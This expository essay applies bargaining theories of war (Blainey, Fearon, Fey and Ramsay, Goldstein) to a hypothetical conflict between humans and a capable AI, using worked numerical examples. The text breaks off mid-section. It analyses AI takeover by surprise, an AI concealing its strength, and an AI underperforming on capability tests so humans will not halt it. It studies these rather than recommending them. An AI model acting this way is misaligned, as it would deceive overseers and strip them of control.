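# Misjudged strength as a cause of conflict between humans and capable AI

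## How disagreement about strength can lead to war

Misjudged strength is one of the standard explanations of why wars begin. Its best-known proponent is the historian Geoffrey Blainey, who argued in *The Causes of War* (1973) that wars usually start when two sides disagree about which of them is stronger, and usually end when the fighting has brought them to agree. Blainey was writing about states, but his argument applies to any two parties who want incompatible things, can hurt each other and have to guess how a fight would go. Humans and a capable AI system could one day be two such parties. Humans might underrate what the AI could do, and the AI might misjudge how long human societies would hold out or how well they would act together. Greater intelligence might or might not protect the AI from such mistakes.

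### Blainey's reading of three centuries of war

Blainey looked for patterns in how all the international wars since 1700 started and stopped, according to Jane Takes on History's *Why Do We Have Wars Part II* (2022), a blog summary with page references. He did not begin with the thesis that made the book famous, and in the first preface, quoted in Rationale Magazine, he admits that he was originally convinced by some of the explanations the book weakens or refutes. According to a review for the Hoover Institution, the explanations it argues against include the ideas that rulers go to war to unite a troubled country, that arms races cause wars and that wars break out by accident.

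Blainey repeatedly found that leaders were confident on the eve of war. *The Paradoxes of War*, Lehmann's review of the 2025 edition of Blainey's book, quotes his remark that each of the opposing leaders expected victory, "a result which was obviously impossible". According to the Hoover Institution review, Blainey holds that war is highly likely when two nations disagree deeply on a vital issue and both expect to win easily. It is unlikely when neither is confident, or when both expect victory only after long fighting.

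Strength here means relative power, which is each side's chance of winning if they fought. Blainey thought that leaders judged it from at least seven things: military force, the likely behaviour of other countries, unity or discord at home and in the enemy's country, memories of earlier wars, the economy's ability to sustain a war, nationalism and ideology, and the personalities of those in charge. Jane Takes on History counts five of the seven as matters of subjective judgment, which leaders sometimes get wrong.

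The First World War suited the theory particularly well. British leaders based their confidence on their country's financial power, and German leaders based theirs on superior military technology and strategy. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024), a survey of the formal theory, takes this example from Blainey. Neither kind of strength was secret, so the two governments could have agreed on every fact about money and weapons and still disagreed about which would decide the war. Most military experts also expected an industrial war to be short. Ivan Bloch, a Warsaw banker, had argued in six volumes in 1897 and 1898 that it would be long, murderous and fought from trenches, but policy makers ignored him, as Lehmann notes.

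Blainey explains peace with the same account in reverse. He calls war "the most reliable and most objective test" of who is stronger, and once both sides accept the result, they can bargain again. He therefore rejected the old belief that an even balance of power keeps the peace and thought a clear preponderance does it better, as Kirkus Reviews reported when the book came out. Passages that the blog wiser today (2007) copied from the book add that power was most lopsided at the end of a decisive war, and that decisive wars tended to bring longer periods of peace.

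According to Chicago Policy Review's *Causes of War*, the theory is hard to check because researchers often infer leaders' optimism after the war, either wrongly or from too little evidence. Hindsight makes this worse, since a government that gave itself a 40% chance of winning and lost may have judged the odds correctly. Blainey dismissed "miscalculation" as a cause of war because somebody miscalculates before every war, so the word describes the event without explaining it. His own thesis avoids this objection only because it concerns a disagreement between two estimates, not an error in one of them. Jane Takes on History also warns that not every disagreement leads to war, and prose history does not show how much disagreement is enough.

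### War as a failed bargain

Blainey compared diplomats to merchants. Each country has something like a selling price and a buying price for a concession, and sometimes the prices are too far apart for a sale. Political scientists later worked this comparison into a model. The central paper, James Fearon's *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), showed that under very broad conditions there is some settlement that two rational states would both prefer to a risky and costly fight. The puzzle is why they fail to reach it. Fearon points out that lawyers and economists had met the same puzzle in court cases. A trial costs both parties money, so they ought to settle, and early studies explained the cases that went to trial by the parties' different expectations of the verdict.

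Applying such a model to an AI requires assuming that the AI has goals of its own and the means to fight for them. It would keep pursuing some outcomes when humans wanted others, and it could fight using computer intrusions, money, machines or people who take its side. A program that only answers questions has no demands to make, and an AI that humans could switch off at no risk would have to accept whatever they gave it because it would have no chance of winning. The model also treats "the AI" and "humans" as one party each, which is a large simplification, especially for humans.

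Let everything in dispute, say control over some stock of computing power, money and land, have a total size of 1. A fight is a costly lottery. The winner takes all of the stake, the loser gets nothing, and each side pays a cost whatever the outcome. This cost of conflict is what a side loses by fighting, win or lose, as a share of what is at stake. Four numbers then describe the situation:

- p_AI is the AI's estimate of its own chance of winning.
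- p_H is the humans' estimate of that same chance, the AI's, so that they put their own chance at 1 − p_H.
- c_AI and c_H are the costs of conflict for the AI and for humans.

By its own reckoning, the AI can expect p_AI − c_AI from a fight. It will therefore accept no settlement that gives it a smaller share than that. Humans expect (1 − p_H) − c_H from a fight. If a settlement gives the AI a share x, humans keep 1 − x, and they prefer this to fighting as long as 1 − x is at least 1 − p_H − c_H. Rearranged, that means that x can be no larger than p_H + c_H. A share that suits both sides exists only if the AI's minimum does not exceed the humans' maximum:

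p_AI − c_AI ≤ p_H + c_H

which is the same as

p_AI − p_H ≤ c_AI + c_H

The gap in estimates, p_AI − p_H, is the AI's estimate of its chance of winning minus the humans' estimate of that same chance. The total cost of fighting is c_AI + c_H. The bargaining range is the set of settlements that both sides prefer to fighting. Here it includes every share for the AI from p_AI − c_AI up to p_H + c_H, so its width is the total cost minus the gap. If the two sides agree about the odds, the gap is zero and the width equals the total cost. In that case, Baliga and Sjöström show that both sides always do better than war if each gets a share equal to its chance of winning.

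When the gap is above zero, the AI's estimate of its own chance and the humans' estimate of theirs add up to more than 1, so they cannot both be right. This is called mutual optimism. It need not end in war, because the gap rules out every possible deal only when it is larger than the combined losses the two sides expect from fighting. Scholars dispute whether mutual optimism can explain a war between two fully rational sides. Fey and Ramsay call the explanation theoretically incoherent, while *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (Slantchev and Tarar, 2011) defends it.

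The condition also bears on Blainey's argument against the balance of power. The chances of winning matter only through the difference between the two sides' estimates, so an even match is no more dangerous in itself than a lopsided one. If preponderance keeps the peace, it must do so by bringing those estimates closer together, because a large and visible advantage is harder to disagree about.

The model has limits that matter for AI. Baliga and Sjöström assume that the parties can divide the stake into any shares, which excludes disputes, such as some over sacred places, in which nothing short of complete victory will do. Agreement about the odds would also do much less for peace if an AI cared only about total control, or if humans refused on principle to yield any control to a machine. In Fearon's account, the other standard cause of war is a promise that the other side has no good reason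 to trust. A state that expects its rival to grow much stronger may fight now, even if the two agree exactly on the odds, because nothing would hold the rival to today's terms later.

### An example in numbers

Suppose a fight would cause losses worth 0.1 of the stake to the AI and 0.2 to humans. In the model, a deal is then possible only if the AI's estimate of its chance of winning is at most 0.3 higher than the humans' estimate. If the AI puts its chance at 0.8 and humans put it at 0.3, the gap is 0.5. The AI wants at least 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 of the stake, but humans offer at most 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, so there is no deal.

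Nothing in this calculation used the AI's true chance of winning. The deal fails if the AI is right, if humans are right, and if the truth lies somewhere in between. The truth does decide who pays for the failure:

| True chance that the AI wins | What the AI can expect from the fight | What humans can expect from the fight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (the AI is right) | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| 0.55 (both are wrong) | 0.45 | 0.25 |
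| 0.3 (humans are right) | 0.2 | 0.5 |

In the top row, humans would have done better to give the AI the 0.7 it wanted and keep 0.3 than to fight. In the bottom row, the AI would have done better to accept the humans' best offer of 0.5. In the middle row, each side would have done better by accepting the other's terms, since the AI would have had 0.5 instead of 0.45 and humans 0.3 instead of 0.25. The fight destroys 0.3 of the stake in every row.

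The same numbers can illustrate Blainey's account of how wars end. Suppose the AI does worse in the first months of fighting than it expected but better than humans expected, so it lowers its estimate of its chance of winning to 0.6 and humans raise their estimate of the AI's chance to 0.4. If the losses from further fighting would still be 0.1 for the AI and 0.2 for humans, the AI will now accept 0.5 or more and humans will concede up to 0.6, so they can settle. This requires a war slow enough for both sides to learn from it and a loser still able to negotiate. A sudden and complete seizure of power by an AI would meet neither requirement.

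The costs of war are estimates too. If both sides in the example had expected a long and ruinous fight, with costs of 0.25 for the AI and 0.35 for humans, the same disagreement about the odds would have left room for a deal between 0.55 and 0.65. Leaders who expect low costs have less room for a deal when they disagree about who would win, which is why the neglect of Bloch's volumes matters. A side can also misjudge what the other is willing to bear, and then it may ask for too much even though a deal exists. In an example of Blainey's that Baliga and Sjöström quote, Joseph of Austria sent troops into Bavaria in January 1778 believing that the old and gouty Frederick of Prussia would not fight, but Frederick did.

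Two sides that make the same mistake can still settle. Suppose the true chance of an AI victory is 0.8, but both sides believe it is 0.3. The AI will accept anything above 0.2 and humans will concede up to 0.5, so a wide range of deals is possible. The AI gets less than its strength would justify, but there is no war. If the AI alone then learns the true chance, its minimum rises to 0.7. That is more than humans will concede, so the AI's more accurate estimate has made a deal impossible.

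An AI that judges its own strength accurately may still go to war if humans underestimate it. Suppose the AI knows it has a 0.8 chance of winning, and that fighting would destroy 0.1 of the value of what is in dispute for the AI and 0.2 for humans. A settlement acceptable to both sides then exists only if humans put the AI's chance at 0.5 or higher, so their estimate can fall short by at most 0.3, the sum of the two losses. If they put it at 0.4, they will offer at most 0.6, while the AI expects 0.7 from fighting. To prevent the war, the AI would have to convince humans that it is stronger than they think, and they would have reason to doubt it, since a weak AI would gain by making the same claim.

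## Whether two rational sides can both expect to win

How much greater intelligence would protect an AI from such a war depends on why the two sides disagree about their strength. If both can expect to win only when one of them has reasoned badly, a better reasoner should avoid its own mistakes and might correct the other side's. Intelligence gives less protection if even two flawless reasoners can disagree about who would win. Political scientists have debated whether they can for about thirty years, mostly using small mathematical models.

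### Why equal information should give equal estimates

Fearon lists three reasons leaders might disagree about the odds. Emotion may bias them, for example when they believe their own rhetoric about the courage of their soldiers. War may be so complicated that analysts draw different conclusions from the same facts. Or each side may have private information about its own strength or resolve.

Fearon accepts only private information as a fully rational cause of both sides expecting to win. He takes from the game theorist John Harsanyi the principle that two rational people with the same information about an uncertain event should hold the same beliefs about it. By that standard, analysts who have the same facts and still disagree do so because their reasoning is limited. Blainey's explanation also fails to meet the standard, since he traced optimism to "moods which cannot be grounded in fact".

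Harsanyi's principle depends on a common prior, the assumption that two parties would hold the same beliefs if they had the same evidence. Robert Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) proves that if two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge, then those probabilities are equal, even if the two people have seen different evidence. Something is common knowledge when both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

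Suppose an AI has a secret tool for breaking into military networks and humans have a secret defence. Each works with probability 0.5, independently of the other, and both sides know this. Only the AI knows whether its tool works, and only humans know whether their defence does. If both work or both fail, the AI has a 0.5 chance of winning a fight. If only the tool works, the AI's chance is 0.9, and if only the defence works, it is 0.1.

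Suppose the AI's tool and the humans' defence both work, but each side is unsure about the other's. The AI averages its chances of winning if the defence fails (0.9) and if it works (0.5), and gets 0.7. Humans average the AI's chances if the tool works (0.5) and if it is broken (0.1), and get 0.3. If the damage from fighting would equal 0.1 of the stake for the AI and 0.2 for humans, the AI will accept no less than 0.6 and humans will concede no more than 0.5, so they can't reach a deal. Now suppose both honestly announce their estimates. An AI with a broken tool would have announced 0.3, so humans can infer from the 0.7 that the tool works. The AI can likewise infer from the humans' estimate that the defence works. Both now put the AI's chance at 0.5, and both would prefer a deal giving the AI any share between 0.4 and 0.7 to fighting.

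Harvey Lederman's *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2015) examines four assumptions that Aumann uses in his proof but leaves out of his summary of the theorem. One is that it is common knowledge between the two people that they share a prior and that each revises it by the standard rule of probability. Humans facing an AI would have to know that the AI met these conditions, and the AI would have to know that they knew.

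### Why they do not simply tell each other

The announcements in the example were honest, but an AI can have a reason to lie. Humans with a working defence will concede up to 0.7 if they believe that the AI's tool works, but only 0.3 if they believe it is broken. An AI with a broken tool therefore gains by announcing 0.7, and humans who realise this will ignore the announcement. An AI with a working tool could prove its strength by demonstrating the tool, but humans could then repair the weakness that it exploits.

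Fearon argues that two sides with private information would both gain by sharing it, because that would reveal a settlement. But each side also has reason to exaggerate its strength to get better terms, and to hide its plans so that it can fight well if war comes. Private information causes war only in combination with these motives. In Fearon's model, an announcement that requires no sacrifice leaves the risk of war unchanged, because weak and strong sides would make the same one.

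He illustrates the point with July 1914. On 18 July the German secretary of state predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but Russia's warnings had little effect in Berlin.

A signal carries information only if a weaker party would hesitate to send it. Fearon's examples include building weapons, mobilising troops and staking a leader's reputation at home on a threat. Such signals can increase the danger, because the most convincing ones often create a real risk of war.

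"Rationalist Explanations for War" uses the 1904 war between Russia and Japan as an example of a disagreement about strength. Russian leaders and most European observers were almost certain that Russia would win. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had far better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and its leaders knew more about how much a decade of reform had improved their own army. Japan's better estimate did not prevent the war because Russia was setting the terms, and its leaders refused to compromise because they thought Japan too weak to dare attack.

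### What a willingness to fight gives away

Even if neither side believes what the other says, each can watch what the other does. Fey and Ramsay (2007) argue in *Mutual Optimism and War* that each side's willingness to fight reveals so much that two rational sides cannot go to war out of mutual optimism.

In a dice game, Alice and Bob each roll a die and look only at their own. Each then says whether they want to bet that their number is higher. If both agree, the winner gains 1, the loser loses 1, and each pays a fee of less than one sixth. If either declines, no money changes hands.

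Suppose Alice ignores what Bob's choice implies about his roll. She will bet on a 4, 5 or 6, since a 4 beats three numbers and loses to only two, and Bob will do the same. But if Bob bets only on a 4 or better, Alice's 4 can at best tie, so she should stop betting on it, and so should he. A 5 then meets only 5s and 6s, so both should stop betting on it as well. That leaves only 6s, which tie, so both players would lose the fee, and nobody bets on any roll.

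Fey and Ramsay then replace the players with two countries and the dice with private reports on troops or allies. They make these assumptions:

- The countries have a common prior.
- War happens only if both stand firm, so either can avoid it by choosing a settlement.
- The terms of that settlement may depend on who is really stronger, but not on how the countries behave in the crisis.
- War is public, so when it is about to start, both know it and know that the other knows it.

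The proof starts with all the situations in which both countries would stand firm. Because war is public, both know when they are in one of them. On average across these situations, each country's chance of winning must be at least its share of the settlement plus its cost of fighting, or it would have settled. Both the chances of winning and the shares sum to 1, so adding the two requirements would make 1 at least as large as 1 plus both costs. That is impossible, so there are no such situations.

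The same inference would prevent the fight in the example of the tool and the defence. Suppose a settlement giving the AI 0.55 is available. At first both sides would rather fight, since the AI expects 0.6 from a war and humans expect 0.5, which is more than the 0.45 they would keep. But an AI with a broken tool would expect 0.2 from a war and would take the settlement, so humans who see the AI refuse can conclude that the tool works. They now expect 0.3 from a war, so they settle.

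Fey and Ramsay also show that their result holds even when leaders reason imperfectly in some ways, such as accepting good news but ignoring bad news, or drawing no conclusion from the absence of a report. The result can fail when a leader rules out the true situation, for instance by assuming the other side could not win when in fact it would. It therefore excludes some forms of bias as causes of war, but more severe forms could still cause it.

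### When one side can end the talks

Slantchev and Tarar object to Fey and Ramsay's assumption that either side can secure peace on its own. In one of their examples, each country expects a quarter of the stake from war, while the available settlement gives one country four fifths and the other one fifth. The country offered a fifth would rather fight. In Fey and Ramsay's setup it cannot fight, because its rival can impose the settlement by choosing to negotiate. Unlike someone declining a bet, a country in a crisis can avoid war only by offering the other side something at least as good as fighting.

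Their alternative is the standard ultimatum model. A side satisfied with the status quo makes a single offer, and a dissatisfied side either accepts it or goes to war. The dissatisfied side knows whether it is strong or weak, but the side making the offer knows only the probability that it is strong. Suppose humans make the offer to an AI, which has a 0.8 chance of winning a war if it is strong and a 0.3 chance if it is weak, and the costs of fighting are again 0.1 for the AI and 0.2 for humans. A strong AI will accept nothing below 0.7, while a weak one will accept 0.2.

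Humans can buy certain peace by offering 0.7 and keeping 0.3. Or they can offer 0.2, which leaves them with 0.8 if the AI is weak and with a war worth nothing to them if it is strong. The low offer pays whenever the probability that the AI is strong is below

(0.8 − 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.2) = 0.625.

If humans think there is a 0.6 probability that the AI is strong, the low offer is worth 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 to them on average, slightly more than the 0.3 they could get safely. So they will make the low offer, and if the AI is strong, there will be a war even though neither side has reasoned badly.

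Slantchev and Tarar say that in this model war happens if, and only if, both sides are optimistic. This depends on their definition of optimism, which counts the side making the offer as optimistic whenever it is confident enough of facing a weak opponent to risk an offer that a strong one would reject. In the numbers above, humans think the AI is probably strong and put its average chance of winning at 0.6, so they do not expect to win. The gap between their estimate and the strong AI's is 0.2, less than the combined costs of 0.3, so there are settlements that both sides would prefer to war. Humans pass these over because they hope for a better one. Two rational sides can therefore go to war because of unequal information even when they don't both expect to win and their estimates are close enough to allow a deal.

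Fey and Ramsay had anticipated the ultimatum model and objected to its rules. Once the AI rejects the low offer, humans know that it is strong and would like to raise their offer, but the rules do not let them. Fey and Ramsay argue that if the two sides could still talk, one would always contact the other before fighting began. One of Slantchev and Tarar's two replies is that a refusal does not fully reveal the opponent's strength if that strength can take more than two levels. In their example, the opponent's chance of winning is a quarter, a half or three quarters. After a first refusal, the side making the offers would raise its terms only enough to satisfy an opponent of middle strength, and the strongest opponent would still fight.

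Their other reply is that neither side has a reason to concede anything unless someone can end the talks by attacking, and a hotline that can always delay war prevents that. They prove that in a game where the contented side can keep talking whenever the other side chooses war, the division of the stake never changes, however strong the dissatisfied side is.

They also argue that someone with a strong hand in a bet wants to look weak so that the other side will play, whereas in a crisis strong and weak countries both want to look strong so that the other side will concede. Standing firm is therefore poorer evidence of strength than agreeing to a bet, because a weak country may stand firm as a bluff.

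In their rejoinder, *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, Fey and Ramsay (2011) maintain that when either side can start a war alone, war and mutual optimism can each occur without the other. The ultimatum example supports them on this narrow point, since "both expect to win" describes it badly. On whether rational sides with different information can fight, the two pairs of researchers are closer than their titles suggest, because Fey and Ramsay never denied that private information can lead to war in ways other than mutual optimism.

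The ultimatum is the more realistic setup for humans and an AI, because an AI that decided to attempt a takeover would not need human consent to begin and would probably rely on surprise. Humans would then have no moment when they knew war was coming and could still reconsider, and Fey and Ramsay's reassuring inference depends on such a moment.

### Starting from different beliefs

Both setups give the two sides a common prior. Without one, war between careful reasoners is easy to explain. *Bargaining and the Nature of War* (Smith and Stam, 2004) models two nations that start with different beliefs about which of them would win if a war were fought to a decisive end. Smith and Stam explain this in *Divergent Beliefs in “Bargaining and the Nature of War”* (2006), a reply to criticism from Fey and Ramsay. Their model treats war as a random walk, in which the advantage moves back and forth step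 by step. One result is that later disputes are less likely to lead to fighting after a long war than after a short one. That fits Blainey's idea that both sides learn from war who is stronger, since they have more chances to learn in a longer war.

Two sides can see the same evidence and still disagree if they started with different estimates. Suppose the AI begins as if it had already seen its intrusions succeed in eight trials out of ten, and humans begin as if they had seen two successes in ten. Both then watch the same ten trials, of which six succeed. The AI now puts the success rate at 14 in 20, or 0.7, and humans put it at 8 in 20, or 0.4, though neither has made a mistake or hidden anything. If they had instead watched a hundred trials with sixty successes, their estimates would be about 0.62 and 0.56. The disagreement shrinks with evidence, but there are very few trials to learn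 from when a contest has never happened before.

Fey and Ramsay object that differing priors describe a disagreement without explaining where it came from. They also prove that any model with differing priors can be rewritten as one in which the two sides share a prior but process information imperfectly, and vice versa. The same disagreement can therefore be modeled as either a difference of outlook or an error. The distinction matters for AI because a better reasoner should be able to correct an error but has no particular reason to change its outlook.

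Jonathan Kirshner's *Rationalist Explanations for War?* (2000) challenged the idea that equal information should produce equal estimates. Kirshner argued that war is so complex that experts who know the same things will still disagree about how it will go. Fearon had called such disagreement entirely plausible but had classed it as a failure of full rationality. Which view is stronger depends largely on whether the shared facts support a single correct probability, as they do for a coin or a die. In 1914, no earlier war resembled the coming one closely enough to settle whether British money or German technology would count for more. It is hard to say what a perfect reasoner would have concluded in such a case, so Kirshner's position looks stronger than Fearon's there.

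Erik Gartzke argues in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that chance partly determines whether they lead to war in a particular case. If he is right, we can't fully explain why one crisis ended in war and another did not, and even an excellent forecaster could only estimate how likely war was.

### Optimism as a bias

Blainey thought leaders' optimism came from mood and pride, and psychologists have since collected evidence that people in general overrate themselves. In *Overconfidence and War* (2004), Dominic Johnson applied this research to international crises. He argued that mentally healthy people tend towards "positive illusions", inflated views of their own abilities, control over events and prospects. On his account, these illusions helped our ancestors persevere and bluff rivals, and they now help cause wars that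 neither side should have expected to win.

*Overconfidence in Wargames* (Johnson and colleagues, 2006) reports an experiment in which volunteers led imaginary countries in a dispute over diamonds near a border, and could bargain or attack. Before playing, they predicted how they would rank among all the players. On the whole they expected to do better than they did, and those with the highest expectations were more likely to attack. Men were more overconfident than women and attacked more often. Testosterone levels were related to expectations across the whole group but not within either sex, so the experiment could not separate the hormone's effect from that of other differences between the sexes.

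The experiment supports a link between overconfidence and aggression, but the evidence has limits. The researchers measured confidence rather than assigning it at random, so some other trait may have made people both confident and warlike. Predictions of rank can show that a group is overconfident, because only half its members can finish in the top half, but they can't show that a particular attacker misjudged a particular opponent. The volunteers also had little to lose, whereas real leaders have more to lose, advisers to consult and time to reconsider.

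In Fey and Ramsay's extension to imperfect reasoners, overconfidence can lead to war only if it survives seeing that the opponent is also ready to fight. Overlooking some bad news is not enough. Someone who thinks "they are bluffing" or "they are fools" whenever the other side stands firm has that kind of overconfidence, and Russian leaders in 1904 came close to it.

### What greater intelligence could do about each source

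Two sides can misjudge their relative power because of private information, bias, differing priors or outcomes that nobody can predict well. Greater intelligence would help a party with each of these problems in a different way.

A capable AI might uncover some private information by inferring it from scattered public facts or by spying, as Japan did before 1904. It could not learn facts that do not exist yet, such as how a government will react to an attack that the government has never imagined. Learning more about humans also would not tell humans anything about the AI. The more of its strength the AI hid, the more likely humans would be to offer it too little, and greater intelligence would not make its claims about its strength easier to believe.

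Intelligence seems more likely to reduce bias than the other causes of misjudgment. An AI has no evolutionary history of bluffing rivals, and in principle it could check its forecasts against results and correct a habit of optimism. But its training could also, in principle, give it biases of its own, and its reasoning ability might not protect it if it used that ability to defend a conclusion it favoured. Even an unbiased AI would face humans who were still biased.

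When two sides disagree because they have different priors, they need evidence that both accept to bring their estimates together. A better reasoner could learn more from each observation and might design tests whose results would quickly narrow the disagreement. Thinking harder alone would not bring the estimates together, because in a model like Smith and Stam's each side already reasons correctly from its own prior.

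A separate difficulty is that some wars are hard for anyone to predict. Two sides can then disagree about who would win because no calculation can show either of them to be wrong, though both might also put the odds at even. Greater intelligence should help a great deal when the obstacle is the number of known facts, but much less when the result depends on chance or on what millions of people will decide once fighting starts. An intelligent party could still recognise how little it knows and distrust its own confident estimates. Such caution could keep the peace if the AI had much to lose from a failed attempt, but an AI that expected its position to worsen might accept the uncertainty and fight anyway.

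## Goldstein's argument that humans and AI would misjudge each other

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the bargaining model to AI and argues that humans and AI would be unusually likely to disagree about who would win. The paper circulated as a preprint in 2024, and the journal *AI & Society* published it online in July 2025 and in print in January 2026. An online exchange between Matthew Barnett and Wei Dai partly inspired the paper. Barnett had used the same model to reach a much more hopeful conclusion.

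### Barnett's case for compromise

Barnett works at Mechanize, a start-up that makes training environments for AI. In April 2024, commenting on Leong's post *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* (2024), he argued that war is usually costlier, riskier and more wasteful than trade for rational parties who know enough about each other and can negotiate, even if their goals are opposed. Economists often model people, firms and countries as caring nothing for outsiders, yet these models rarely predict that war will be the norm.

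Barnett noticed that most people accept this reasoning in other cases. They expect genetically engineered humans, or human minds running on computers, to trade with ordinary humans even after becoming far more capable. When he asked why AIs would be different, people usually answered that the engineered humans would share our values. But in the model, peace is attractive because war harms both sides, whatever they value. In his December 2024 post *Consider granting AIs freedom*, he proposed giving AIs legal freedoms so that they would have less reason to rebel or steal.

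Dai replied that an AI might put its chance of winning at 99% while humans put theirs at 50%. Each would then demand more than the other would grant. He added that people can use a long record of human wars to estimate their chances in a new one, but no such record exists for wars with AI. Barnett accepted that a war was plausible but doubted that it was the default. He said that humans already misjudge each other, yet most of them live in peace at any given time, and he asked why making one side more rational would lead to more war.

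Peace sometimes depends on a mistake that both sides share, so correcting only one side's error can remove a deal that was available before. Barnett is right that wars are rare, but his argument requires both sides to have adequate information, and Goldstein thinks humans and AI would lack it.

### How much disagreement rules out a deal

Goldstein treats the cost of conflict as damage to the stake itself. Fighting destroys a fraction d of everything in dispute, and the winner takes the rest. An AI that puts its chance of winning at p_AI expects p_AI × (1 − d) from a war. Humans who put the AI's chance at p_H expect (1 − p_H) × (1 − d). A deal exists only if these two amounts add up to no more than 1, which is the whole stake. Rearranged, the condition is

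p_AI − p_H ≤ d / (1 − d)

Goldstein's examples assume that war would destroy a fifth of the stake, which makes the right-hand side 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. War then follows if the gap in estimates is larger than 0.25. For example, an AI that gives itself a 0.6 chance wants at least 0.48 of the stake. Humans who put the AI's chance at 0.4 also want at least 0.48, so there is a little room for a deal. If they put the AI's chance at 0.3, they want at least 0.56, and no deal is possible.

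The preprint gives a different formula, apparently because of a slip in notation. Under that formula, no deal exists when A's assessment of p(1 − d) exceeds B's assessment of 1 − p(1 − d), where p is A's chance of winning. Taken literally, this makes war depend on the sum of the two estimates of p instead of the difference between them. With d at 0.2, if both sides put p at 0.7, the formula predicts war because 0.56 exceeds 0.44, even though the two sides agree. If A puts p at 0.7 and B puts it at 0.3, the formula leaves room for a deal because 0.56 is less than 0.76, although the gap of 0.4 between the estimates rules one out. The mistake is in treating 1 − p(1 − d) as the most that B would concede. B would concede up to 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d), which is everything except what it expects to get from fighting.

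The correction doesn't undermine Goldstein's argument, because he goes on to reason about disagreement and never uses the faulty formula. The correct formula also implies, though he doesn't mention it, that no disagreement is large enough to rule out a deal when war would destroy half of the stake. The right-hand side then equals 1. Even if both sides were certain of victory, each would expect only half of the stake from war, so they could split it instead. Misjudgment is therefore dangerous mainly when the expected damage is small.

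Goldstein also cites Fey and Ramsay for the claim that a side that greatly overestimates its chances of winning will reject any reasonable offer. The claim follows from the arithmetic, but Fey and Ramsay are an odd source for it, since their main result is that two rational sides would not go to war out of mutual optimism if either could secure peace on its own.

### Seven reasons the odds would be hard to estimate

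Goldstein lists seven features of a conflict with AI that would make its outcome hard to predict:

- Tests of AI capabilities are weak.
- The fighting might take unfamiliar forms.
- Humans and AIs have very different bodies.
- There have been no earlier wars between them.
- Humans can't see how AI systems arrive at their plans.
- AI systems often behave unpredictably in new settings.
- AIs make decisions at a different speed.

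He acknowledges that this list is not yet an argument for expecting war, since optimists may reply that victory could be difficult to estimate "in the same way for both parties".

The optimists' reply is strong. Suppose both sides think the AI's chance of winning could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9, with every value equally likely. Each then puts the AI's chance at 0.5 on average and is willing to settle near the middle. Their uncertainty doesn't shrink the bargaining range, because only the averages enter the calculation. It might even make them more careful if both had a lot to lose.

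Ignorance can still produce disagreement by chance. Suppose each side's estimate has an independent random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. If war would destroy a fifth of the stake, the gap would be too large for a deal about 4% of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.2, it would be too large about 19% of the time. Even the larger errors usually leave a deal possible, and half the time they make the two sides jointly too pessimistic. The calculation also assumes that neither side learns anything from the other's confidence. If both relied on the same faulty tests, their errors would be similar and the gap would be smaller.

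Four of the seven features affect both sides in much the same way. Goldstein suggests that an AI might care little about territory and fight instead over information or control of parts of the internet, which neither side has any experience of. He points out that biological and chemical weapons may do nothing to an AI, but both sides can work out that a virus does not infect a computer chip. It is harder for either side to work out how such differences add up. Goldstein also says that AIs may decide things in nanoseconds and that it is difficult to predict how this would affect the odds, but he gives no reason to think the AI would find it easier.

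Humans and AI also have no earlier wars to learn from, so disagreements about strength that have other causes persist. Goldstein contrasts this with human rivals, who often have a long history of fighting over the same territory and know a good deal about each other's strength. But those rivals kept fighting anyway, so their history is weak evidence that a record keeps the peace. It doesn't show that a record is useless, since they may have had more to fight over.

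The remaining three features concern only AI, and they are more likely to cause disagreement because the AI might know things about itself that humans don't. The most familiar measure of an AI's abilities is a benchmark, a standard set of tasks or questions with a score. Goldstein notes that nobody can convert a score on multiple-choice questions into a chance of winning a war. An AI might understand its abilities better than humans can from its score. If it expected humans to halt it once they knew its strength, it would also have a reason to perform badly on purpose, as Mohseni (2026) argues in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*.

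Goldstein argues that humans have little insight into how an AI would pursue its goals, because its strategies come from training and nobody writes them down. This makes the two sides' estimates differ only if the AI understands itself better than humans understand it. People know their own plans without knowing how their brains produce them. An AI might likewise know its plans, which would give it private information, but if it did not, both sides would be guessing about them.

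Of the three features, unpredictable behaviour in new settings seems the weakest source of disagreement. A war against humans would be very unfamiliar, so an AI whose behaviour changes in unfamiliar situations may be surprised by its own actions too. The surprise could be a failure as easily as a clever strategy. This feature mainly gives an AI reason to be cautious about its own forecasts.

### Three reasons the two sides would disagree

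Goldstein then gives three reasons to expect the estimates to differ. One is that AIs and humans may have "very different epistemologies", so they might analyse the same facts differently and reach different predictions. This would be a real cause of disagreement, since it amounts to a difference in priors.

Another is that humans are likely to be overconfident. Many people doubt that AI systems could ever be full agents, and Goldstein expects some of them to keep assuming that AIs will be docile however capable they are. These people would in effect put their chance of victory at 1, and he says the bargaining model is difficult to apply to them. The model still gives an answer. If war would destroy a fifth of the stake, humans certain of winning would concede at most 0.2 of it, and an AI would prefer war if it put its own chance of winning above 0.25. The situation could be worse in practice,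 because people who don't believe there is anyone to bargain with will not offer even that.

This is his strongest reason, because it predicts the direction of the error. Random mistakes would make humans overrate AI as often as underrate it, but refusing to see AI as an opponent always makes them underrate it. The reason also fits badly with the rest of the paper, which assumes that both parties will by and large act rationally and presents its conclusion as holding even if both play their best strategy. Humans who put their chance of winning at 1 because they can't imagine an AI resisting are not playing their best strategy. They resemble the Russian leaders of 1904, whom Fearon discusses, more than the careful bargainers in the paper's model.

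It is unclear how many people would make this mistake. According to The Debrief's *Conflict or Coexistence?*, a news report on Goldstein's paper, surveys have found that between 38% and 51% of leading AI researchers see at least a 10% chance that advanced AI will lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Those researchers probably think humans could lose. But governments would make the decisions, and an official who has only used AI as an office tool may find it hard to picture humans losing.

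The last of the three is bluffing, which Goldstein thinks would have an unusually large effect with AI because people start out so uncertain about what it can do.

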